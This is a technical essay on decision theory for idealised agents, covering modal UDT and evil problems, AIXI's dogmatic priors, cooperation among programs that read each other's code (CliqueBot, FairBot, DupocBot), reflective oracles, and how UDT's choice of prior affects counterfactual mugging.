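Adding all the consistency axioms at once wouldn't avoid drnickbone's argument. The resulting agent would no longer fit Fallenstein's definition of a modal decision theory, but a designer could still write a game that compares each player's action with that agent's.

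### What the axioms say about T

Modal UDT's axioms play the same role as an EDT agent's prior, since they determine what it expects from each action. But unlike the doubting agent's credence of 0.5, which was inaccurate, everything PA proves about the evil problem is true. Modal UDT loses because of what it can't prove, so a referee who requires only that beliefs be true has nothing to correct.

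On the beliefs-as-input reading, modal UDT is only the search, and the axioms are an input to it. If the referee passes in PA+2 and replays the evil problem, the search finds the best action. For every provably extensional problem, there is some n for which the search succeeds with PA+n, so losing such a problem doesn't show a fault in the search. This reading can still fault other decision theories. Alphabetical decision theory, for example, loses half of these games whatever axioms it is given. But the referee has to choose n after seeing the problem, because a designer who sees n first can always write a problem that defeats the search with that n.

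On the beliefs-as-code reading, modal UDT with PA and modal UDT with PA+2 are different programs, and each has its own evil problem. Fallenstein's definitions fit this reading, because a modal decision theory has a parameter for the universe but none for axioms. So no program, including T, is best for all extensional problems. That doesn't make T worse than its rival, the program that always takes the second action, because the rival has an evil problem too, a very simple one in which the first action has higher utility.

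T's choice can also be defended on either reading. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the optimality theorem is about whether another agent would have done better, not whether the same agent would have done better with a different action. If T had returned the other action in its evil problem, the problem would have compared that action with itself, and T would still have got the second-best outcome. By this standard, which is close to how an FDT agent judges its own options, T made no mistake.

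### Environments that predict by proof

The optimality theorem covers problems that run the agent and respond to its action, but not problems that respond to what can be proved about the agent. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a simple pair of universes in which no modal decision theory can win both. In the first, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent goes left, and bad otherwise. In the second, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent goes right. The agent knows which universe it is in, so it seems to need only to go left in the first and right in the second.

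Suppose, however, that PA were inconsistent. PA would then prove everything, so all the agent's searches for proofs would succeed. A modal decision theory's choice depends on its universe only through the results of such searches, so the agent would act the same way in both universes. PA can prove that this follows from its inconsistency. If PA could also prove that the agent goes left in one universe and right in the other, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA must therefore fail to prove at least one of these two claims, and in that universe the agent gets the bad outcome even if it goes in the correct direction.

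Neither universe is extensional, because the outcome depends on whether PA can prove what the agent does, and PA may be able to prove this for only one of two agents that act the same way. Giving the predictor better axioms helps, though giving them to the agent doesn't. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* observes that if the predictor uses PA+100, an agent can win in both universes by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. For a set of universes that each reward one of N actions, the commenter thinks that some theory can win in all of them exactly when the predictor uses PA+M with M at least N − 1. The failure here comes from the predictor's beliefs, which are part of the environment on either reading.

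Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty if the predictor fills the opaque box only when PA proves that the agent will take one box. Researchers who programmed modal UDT found that it takes its default action in this game. A program that always takes one box gets the million, but modal UDT doesn't, even if one-boxing is its default. PA can't prove that modal UDT's searches will fail, so it can't prove that modal UDT will fall back on its default, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

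*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of UDT that starts by searching for proofs in PA+1 and moves to a stronger system each time a search fails. The agent chooses between a safe action that pays 5 and a risky one that pays 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent will take the safe action, and 10 otherwise. The agent makes only a few searches, so it never uses a system strong enough to prove that PA+100 is consistent. It therefore can't rule out that PA+100 is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the agent will take the safe action. As a result, it takes the 5, while a program that always takes the risky action gets 10.

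In a similar problem of Fallenstein's, the risky action gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives the worst. Modal UDT with PA proves that the risky action would lead to the worst outcome, so it takes the safe one. Its theorem is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the risky action. Similarly, the EDT agent that is certain it will take $1 instead of $100 has true beliefs that keep it from taking the better option.

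### Priors that experience never corrects

Modal agents start with a full description of their universe. An agent that learns from experience instead isn't guaranteed to recover from a bad start. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, Hutter's idealised learning agent. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, updates on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Like the Solomonoff prior, its prior favours environments with short programs. A program's length depends on which universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program) runs it.

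For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little because it changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can make the agent follow almost any rule of behaviour.

To construct it, take an ordinary prior of AIXI's kind, called ξ, and any computable policy π. Define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever once the agent deviates. The new prior is

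½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number and rewards lie between 0 and 1. (In this framework, the weights may add up to less than 1.) As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The agent's credence in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore sticks to π whenever it expects π to earn more than ε.

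Suppose ε is 0.05 and the agent can play either of two slot machines, one that pays 0.1 on average and one that pays 0.9. If π always plays the first machine, the agent is about 95% sure that playing the second will end all future rewards. It values a try at no more than 0.048, so it keeps playing the first machine and never learns what the second one pays.

This prior gives some probability to every computable environment, including the real one. The agent also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly. It is mistaken only about actions it never takes, so a referee who compared its beliefs with what happened would find no error. Occasional accidental actions would expose the mistake. Leike and Hutter likewise suggest making the agent explore, and point to an algorithm called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible. But BayesExp may have to try actions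 that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. It could also meet that standard by falling into a trap where rewards are poor but no action would improve them.

The choice of prior also affects AIXI's score. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a prior like AIXI's. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the examiner uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. An examiner can also make an ordinary AIXI score badly by giving nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. This is an evil problem for AIXI, and the environment doesn't need to simulate AIXI if the examiner knows its first action. For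 any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a prior under which it scores almost as well as possible.

Comparing policies across all environments without a prior does not rank them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy, because for any two policies that differ, one can write an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second where they differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", which depends on the choice of machine.

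A referee who treats beliefs as input would blame the dogmatic prior and have to choose a replacement. Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic machine unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one. The referee could require that a short program be able to translate between the chosen machine and a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard. If beliefs are part of the code, "AIXI" names a family of agents, some of them very stupid, and the family has no single score.

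Modal UDT's axioms are easier to choose than probabilities in one respect. Adding another true consistency axiom doesn't require giving up an earlier one, and once n is large enough for a problem, every larger n works too. Probabilities have a fixed total, so an agent that gives more weight to one environment must give less to others.

### Letting the agent learn how the environment responds

The dogmatic agent never tests its pessimistic beliefs about the actions it avoids. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent that tests optimistic beliefs first. This agent starts with a finite list of "embedders" and a finite list of strategies it could copy. An embedder is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to its player, written as a function that takes an agent and returns a payoff.

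In each round, the agent first applies a "reality filter", which removes the embedders that mispredict the payoffs it gets. For each remaining embedder, it uses a logical inductor to estimate how well it could do by choosing the strategy that looks best under that embedder. It then acts on the embedder with the highest estimate. If the payoff falls short of that estimate, the embedder is less likely to pass the filter next time. The agent doesn't need to take random actions to learn. It can win *Agent Simulates Predictor* because, under the correct embedder, an agent that always one-boxes would get the million.

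But the list of embedders is itself a belief. The agent can never learn a hypothesis that isn't on the list, and an infinite list can be disastrous. For example, suppose a button always gives an electric shock. One hypothesis is that it will shock the agent once and then give a reward forever, another is that the rewards will start after two shocks, and so on. However many shocks the agent has received, the next press will bring the reward under some hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, so the agent keeps pressing.

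Learning the correct embedder doesn't protect the agent from evil problems either. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a version in which the agent takes one of two boxes, one plain and one shiny. The predictor works out which box this particular agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. The shiny box itself is worth $10. After each round, the agent can calculate what it would have earned by always taking the plain box or always taking the shiny one. It switches between them, taking the shiny one slightly more than half the time. It correctly estimates that either fixed strategy would have earned about $500 a round, but it averages only about $5. This refuted an earlier theorem that such an agent would eventually do as well as every strategy on its list.

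One response is to change the definition of fairness. An embedder is "regret-free" if the agent estimates that it wouldn't do better there by optimising for a different environment. In the shiny-box game, the agent would do better if it were deluded about the predictor and always took the plain box, so the definition excludes the game. It allows a version in which the predictor targets whoever is choosing, and every theory gets either $0 or $10 in each round. But the definition favours the agent it was designed for, because another theory can still systematically earn less than that agent in a regret-free environment. Defining "regret-free" separately for each agent would remove the bias, but a simple agent could then disqualify games that seem perfectly fair.

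Even with the helpful definition, nobody has shown that the method works. The conjecture is that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, the agent will eventually do as well as it could by optimising directly for any embedder that keeps passing the filter. The conjecture remained open after one failed proof and two failed disproofs. The last attempt used a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. It would have refuted the conjecture if one of its environments had been regret-free.

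## Can programs with different beliefs cooperate when they read each other's code?

In a program game, every program reads its opponents' source code before it returns an action, much as the designer of an evil problem reads an agent's program before writing the environment. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), players can therefore make credible commitments that aren't possible in ordinary games. Two copies of DefectBot are a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player could get more than 1 by submitting a different program. Both programs cooperate in other equilibria, some of which hold even when the programs have very different beliefs.

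### CliqueBot and the folk theorem

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own (which it can refer to by quining) and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

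In 2004 Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs this method can produce in equilibrium. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs exactly when the players could produce it by randomising independently and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest that the others can hold it to if it responds as well as it can.

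In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, since a player can always defect. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two times in three, they average 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. Both are above 1, so there is a program equilibrium with these unequal payoffs. In it, each program checks whether the opponent's code is the expected one, cooperates at its assigned rate if it is, and defects if it isn't.

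### A difference of one prior

Suppose two CliqueBots each contain a line that records a credence in rain tomorrow, 0.90 in one program and 0.91 in the other, and no other line uses the number. Each program finds that the codes differ and defects, so both get 1 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. For CliqueBot, every character of the code, including the priors, is part of the player. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even a changed comment ends cooperation. McAfee and Howard each invented a version of CliqueBot in the 1980s. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

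One fix is a lenient CliqueBot that skips the line with the prior and compares everything else. This is safe as long as the prior has no effect on play. But suppose the code also makes the program defect if its credence in rain is above 0.95. A player can then submit the same code with a credence of 0.96, pass the comparison and get 3, while its opponent gets 0.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about such tricks. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Then, if players don't randomise over programs, the equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. So if opponents can read everything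 except the priors, and changing the prior can make any program take either action, the players don't cooperate in any such equilibrium. A player that wants others to cooperate with it has to let them see its beliefs, or at least what its beliefs will make it do.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot bases its move on what its opponent will do, regardless of what the opponent's code looks like. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. FairBot is unexploitable provided that PA proves only truths.

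When two FairBots meet, each waits for a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if PA proves "if PA proves p, then p is true", then PA proves p. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The proof goes as follows:

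1. PA can read off from the two programs that if it proves A, then B is true, and if it proves B, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So PA proves that if it proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies only on what each program does when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. The programs don't need identical code, so two FairBots cooperate even if they disagree about rain or are written in different programming languages.

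Programs can cooperate even when their axioms contradict each other. One FairBot might search for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Barasz and colleagues show that these two still cooperate, because both systems contain PA, which is strong enough for the argument. The programs need to share enough beliefs for each to derive the other's cooperation from them.

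The false axiom lowers a FairBot's payoff against some other opponents. One such opponent cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction. PA is consistent, so this opponent always defects. But the FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent can prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0. The FairBot with PA+1 finds no such proof, so it defects and gets 1. The two FairBots follow the same rule and do equally well against each other, but only the one with the false axiom can be exploited.

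### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that this is a real fault. Someone with a cold can go out and infect their friends, which helps the virus, or stay at home. The virus could have mutated into something far worse but almost never does, so it is in effect a CooperateBot. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

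PrudentBot runs the same search as FairBot but also requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this second test. FairBot passes it, but only because the second search uses stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA+1 does. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would defect against its own copy, so lacking that one true axiom would lower both players' payoffs from 2 to 1.

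Here is what each program gets against four opponents:

| | Exact copy | Copy with a different credence in rain | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

### Programs that stop searching

No real computer could run these versions of FairBot and PrudentBot, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if there is nothing to find. Critch studies a FairBot that stops after checking every proof of up to k characters. Two such programs find no proof and defect if k is tiny, but they cooperate if k is large enough. The second result can seem surprising, because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Critch got the large-k case wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked without giving hints.

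To prove this, Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The result covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof, within a length limit, that the opponent will cooperate. Each program's limit has a fixed part plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If the allowance grows fast enough and both fixed parts are large enough, the programs cooperate, even if their code and limits differ.

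It also matters what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux and colleagues call the limited FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open problem of what happens when the two meet, using a symmetry argument that they checked in the proof assistant Lean. In their system of axioms, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another proof of the same length. So a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves against each other. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it 3 and CupodBot 0.

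Two DupocBots both cooperate, so by the same symmetry, two CupodBots with a large enough limit both defect. The CupodBots, which cooperate by default, therefore get 1 each, while the DupocBots, which defect by default, get 2 each. Both pairs use the same axioms and prove only truths. The outcomes differ because DupocBots search for proofs of cooperation and CupodBots search for proofs of defection, and Löb's theorem guarantees that each search succeeds.

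### Running the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code instead of proving things about it. But if both programs do this, the simulations never end. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot avoids this by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one program cooperates without simulating. Every program further up the chain then copies that move, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, each player's program sets off 19 nested simulations on average.

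A program that cooperates with probability q averages 1.1 + 0.9q against this opponent. DefectBot therefore gets 1.1, and a program that always cooperates gets 2, so neither player gains by switching.

Cooper and colleagues value this approach because it treats any two programs that act the same way alike, so a credence in rain matters only if it changes what the program does. The approach also works on opponents that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. But in games with three or more players, the simulations may never end. With two opponents to simulate and ε at 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new simulations on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. Programs of this type can then reach any payoffs that the players could produce together and that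 give everyone more than their minimax payoff. No simulation-based programs can achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem without the shared sequence.

### Seeing only part of the code

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program sees only a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ, and cooperates if it is at or below a threshold. Suppose the added noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and both programs have a threshold of 1. If the measure is 0 before noise is added, both programs always cooperate, and this is an equilibrium.

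If the programs disagree slightly about rain and the measure counts this as a difference of 0.01, each program cooperates 99% of the time and averages 1.99. The same disagreement halved the winnings of two CliqueBots. But someone has to decide whether beliefs count towards the difference and by how much, and that choice has large effects. The paper proves another folk theorem, by which a suitable measure can support any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

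Duclaux and colleagues give each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent may have submitted. One of their programs, TauDupocBot, adds up the probabilities of the opponents that it can prove would cooperate if they knew whom they were facing. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called the caution parameter. The caution parameter is in the code, while the belief is an input set by a rule that determines what each program learns about the other. Unlike DupocBot, TauDupocBot can be exploited, because its belief may give most of the probability to programs other than its actual opponent. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more informative rules led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in an evolutionary model in which successful programs spread.

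### Beliefs that make themselves true

The next example does not appear in these papers, but its programs resemble TauDupocBot with a caution parameter of 0.8. Two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each starts with a credence that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if and only if that credence is at least 0.8.

| Starting credences | Moves | Payoffs | Whose credence was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
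| 1 and 1 | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | Both |
| 0 and 0 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | Both |
| 1 and 0 | The program with credence 1 cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 3 | Neither |

The same rule earns 2 in one of the first two games and 1 in the other. Requiring calibrated beliefs would not remove this difference, because the beliefs in both games are already calibrated.

In the third game both programs are wrong. If the referee corrects both credences to match what happened, the programs swap credences and therefore moves, so both are wrong again. This repeats as long as the referee corrects both together. If the referee instead corrects only the program that started with 1, both credences are 0 and both programs defect. If the referee corrects only the program that started with 0, both cooperate. Either way, the credence the referee left alone becomes true. Whether the rule earns 1 or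 2 therefore depends on which program the referee corrects first.

If beliefs are input, then, the referee has to choose between two accurate descriptions of the game on some basis other than accuracy. If beliefs are code, a program with a fixed credence of 1 always cooperates, so it is CooperateBot, and a program with a fixed credence of 0 is DefectBot. On this reading, two CooperateBots aren't a program equilibrium, because either player could submit DefectBot and get 3, but two DefectBots are. FairBot's cooperation is more stable because its belief about its opponent depends on the opponent's code, so a player who switches to a program that defects also changes what FairBot believes.

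### Reflective oracles

FairBot forms its beliefs by proof, without probabilities. Agents that do use probabilities have trouble predicting each other in Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If two deterministic programs could each work out the other's choice, the one about to lose would switch, making the other's prediction wrong.

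Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. A program can query the oracle about whether another program returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. For example, a program might query whether it will itself return 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program returns 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all such questions at once.

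Suppose the programs with the 0.8 rule get their beliefs from a reflective oracle. Each asks whether the other's probability of cooperating is greater than 0.8, and cooperates if the answer is yes. With some reflective oracles both always cooperate, and with others both always defect. With a third kind, each cooperates exactly 80% of the time and gets an average payoff of 1.8. But no reflective oracle could always answer yes to one program and no to the other, because both answers would be false.

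Fallenstein and colleagues apply the idea to CDT agents that model one another as ordinary parts of the environment and ask the oracle which action is better. The agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', exactly when the oracle answers these questions reflectively. For every Nash equilibrium of the game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to it.

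In the Prisoner's Dilemma this makes no difference, since CDT agents defect whatever they expect, but it matters in a stag hunt. Suppose two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and catching a hare. The stag is worth 5 to each of them if both hunt it and nothing to a hunter who tries alone, while a hare is always worth 4. Hunting the stag has an expected value of 5c, where c is the hunter's credence that the other will join in, so a CDT agent hunts it if c is above 0.8. The same two agents can both hunt the stag and get 5 with one oracle but catch hares and get 4 with another, and their beliefs about each other are correct in both cases.

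These agents don't need a prior over each other's moves, because the oracle replaces it. But they must all consult the same oracle and use the same description of the game. Their beliefs about each other are an input to their decision procedures, though a referee can't change those beliefs for only one player.

### Agents whose priors include themselves

Meulemans and colleagues let each agent have its own prior over the whole universe, including its own actions. They point out that changing the weights in the prior changes the true universe, because the universe contains the agent's policy and the policy depends on the prior. In the standard theory of learning agents, the true environment is the same whatever prior the agent has.

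They illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each agent assigns prior probability α to its opponent being an exact copy and 1 − α to the opponent's policy being drawn independently from a wide range of policies. If an agent has credence p that it faces a copy, its own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates by p. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the other's cooperation raises it by 2, so the agent cooperates once p is above one half.

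Both agents make the same move in every round, which is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the range would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the credence in a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose m is 0.5 after two rounds and 0.4 after three, and never falls below 0.25. If α is 0.3, the credence is 0.46 after two rounds and 0.52 after three, so both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is 0.1, the credence never rises above 0.31, so they always defect, even though they are copies. Both pairs learn to predict the game correctly, but the cooperating pair gets 2 a round and the defecting pair gets 1.

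Meulemans and colleagues favour a large α because a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents. This argument gives a reason to prefer one prior to another before the game starts, and nothing that happens in the game can show that the agents with α = 0.1 chose wrongly.

The same formula shows that agents with different priors can cooperate as long as their priors lead them to the same moves. Agents with α = 0.30 and α = 0.31 both start cooperating in the fourth round and continue, because neither sees evidence that the other isn't a copy. When the priors are α = 0.3 and α = 0.1, only the agent with α = 0.3 cooperates in the fourth round. It gets 0, learns that its opponent isn't a copy, and defects from then on.

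The convergence theorem for such games also allows agents to have different priors, as long as each gives some probability to the universe it is actually in (the "grain of truth" condition). The agents then come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each responds best to the similarities it believes exist and sees nothing that contradicts its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to the equilibrium based on real similarities only for agents that all use the same mixture of possible universes.

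A grain of truth is hard to guarantee. Adding agent 2's actual policy to agent 1's list of possible opponents, if it is missing, changes agent 1's prior and perhaps its policy, and the new policy may be missing from agent 2's list. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity with reflective oracles, or with a similar device of their own that predicts universes in which agents use the same device.

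Accurate predictions may rest on false beliefs about the game. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that never treats its own action as evidence about a copy, but gives prior probability α to an environment that copies whatever the agent does. With a large enough α, two such agents also end up cooperating, because each wrongly thinks its cooperation causes the other's, even though they move at the same time. Each sees exactly the moves it expected, so comparing its predictions with the results would not reveal the mistake.

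All these examples assume that agents see each other's moves and know the payoffs. Without those assumptions, requiring that nothing contradict an agent's beliefs rules out very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are dogmatic priors for the players that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium.

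## Does a bad prior count against an updateless agent?

An agent with a dogmatic prior never takes the actions that would correct that prior. A UDT agent can act on a bad prior even after seeing all the relevant evidence, because it still judges policies by that prior. A bad prior harms a CDT or EDT agent only if it still affects the agent's current beliefs. A bad prior is a lasting fault in the player if the prior belongs to the decision procedure. The alternative is that the problem should supply the prior, but most problems don't specify one.

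### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor that never errs or lies, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it wants $100 from the agent. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent will never meet Omega again, and it couldn't commit to paying before the toss because it hadn't heard of the game.

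CDT and EDT agents keep their money. They know the coin landed tails, so paying simply loses $100. A UDT agent compares policies by its prior. If p is its prior probability of heads, a policy of paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p)

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays if p is above 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. At p = 0.5, paying is worth $4,950.

One commenter defends paying by imagining that the coin lands heads and Omega says it would have given the agent $10,000, but predicted that the agent would refuse to pay on tails. Anyone who heard that would wish to be the kind of person who pays, and heads and tails were equally likely before the toss.

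A follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), asks where the 0.5 in this calculation comes from, since the coin has already landed when the agent hears about the game. Demski makes a related point in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). The story starts with tails, so anyone who applies UDT to it has to work backwards to a prior that gives heads a 50% chance. The story doesn't specify the agent's prior, so the person applying UDT has supplied it.

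Suppose one UDT agent has a prior of 0.5 for heads and another has a prior of 0.005. The second agent assigns paying an expected value of −$49.50, so it refuses. If the coin is fair, the first agent averages $4,950 and the second gets nothing. When Omega asks for the money, both agents are correctly certain that the coin landed tails, so checking only their current beliefs about the coin would reveal no difference between them.

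### What a UDT agent can still learn

A UDT agent doesn't ignore evidence, because its policy can assign a different action to each observation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe when such an agent acts as if it had updated. They split the expected utility of a policy π into one term for each possible observation o:

E(u | π) = Σ P(o | π) × E(u | π, o)

If the agent's action after observing o affects only o's term in the expected utility, the best action is the one an updating agent would take. The prior weight on o scales that term but doesn't change which action is best. In counterfactual mugging, however, paying after tails raises the payoff after heads, so the two terms can't be considered separately.

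Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands on the losing side and offers $100 if it lands on the winning side. Before the toss that counts, the agent sees some demonstration tosses.

In one version, Omega bases the prize on what the agent would do after seeing those same demonstrations. The agent should estimate the bias from these demonstrations and pay if the chance of the winning side is above 1/11. After ten losing tosses in a row, that chance is 1/12, so the agent refuses to pay.

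In another version, Omega awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the demonstrations it might have seen. UDT then recommends paying no matter what the demonstrations show. Paying even after ten losing tosses raises the overall chance of paying, which makes the agent more likely to get the prize whenever the coin lands on the winning side.

So if a UDT agent starts with a broad prior about the coin, evidence can correct that prior in the first version but not in the second. The agent learns from an observation if the predictor also takes that observation into account.

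### UDT has to bring its own prior

In an observation-calibrated problem, the agent's beliefs after each observation match the frequencies. Demski points out that UDT defines an optimal procedure for each such problem, but not one procedure that is optimal for all of them. The procedure receives only the agent's current beliefs and options, which may not reveal the prior.

For example, suppose that one problem uses a fair coin and another uses a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. In both problems, the agent's state after the toss includes only that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100, not which coin was used. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average with the fair coin and loses $89.90 on average with the other. A procedure that takes only the agent's current state as input has to give the same answer in both problems, so it can't be optimal in both. A UDT procedure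 with the right prior built in is optimal in either one, but the two problems need different priors and therefore different procedures.

Demski considers this a real disadvantage of UDT. He thinks one of the main philosophical questions for its supporters is what an agent's prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should already contain. CDT and EDT may be optimal in fewer problems, but they avoid this disadvantage because they need only the agent's current state.

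The drawback is small if agents come with a prior anyway, as AIXI does. It is larger if an agent's concepts change, because a prior written in the old terms assigns no probabilities to claims in the new ones.

This makes it harder to treat beliefs as input. A referee can correct an EDT agent by changing its current credences. A UDT agent's current credences may already be correct while its prior is wrong, so the referee would have to change the prior, which Demski's decision problems don't include.

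### Lizard World

According to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, agents need broad priors to learn from experience, but a broad prior is also dangerous for UDT. Suppose a UDT agent's prior gives Earth and Lizard World a 50% chance each. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. They make an exception for their own offer, which is itself a counterfactual mugging. On Earth, Omega proposes the usual game with a fair coin.

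Let R be the lizards' reward in dollars. A policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × 4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × R. The agent therefore refuses if R is above 4,950, even though it can see that it is on Earth and knows it will never meet a lizard. If the prior gave Lizard World only a 1% chance, the agent would refuse if R were above 490,050.

Commenters on Nesov's post had raised a similar problem in 2009. They imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only if 4,950(1 − q) is greater than 10,000q, which means q must be below about 0.33. A critic objected that one can just as easily invent a third being who cancels out No-mega.

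A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* made the same objection to Lizard World, that other worlds might punish what the lizards reward. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he doubts that all these incentives cancel out. He still expects that an agent with a broad prior would often act more on imaginary worlds than on what it knows about its own, unless the agent's designers had this problem in mind.

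Wei Dai asked why the problem should be special to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might be convinced that a God who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. A reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, and Dai saw no reason why it wouldn't also solve the lizard problem. Demski replied that UDT has both problems and that the lizards are harder to deal with. An updating agent can stop considering Lizard World once it finds itself on Earth, but a UDT agent still gives the lizards' reward the same weight.

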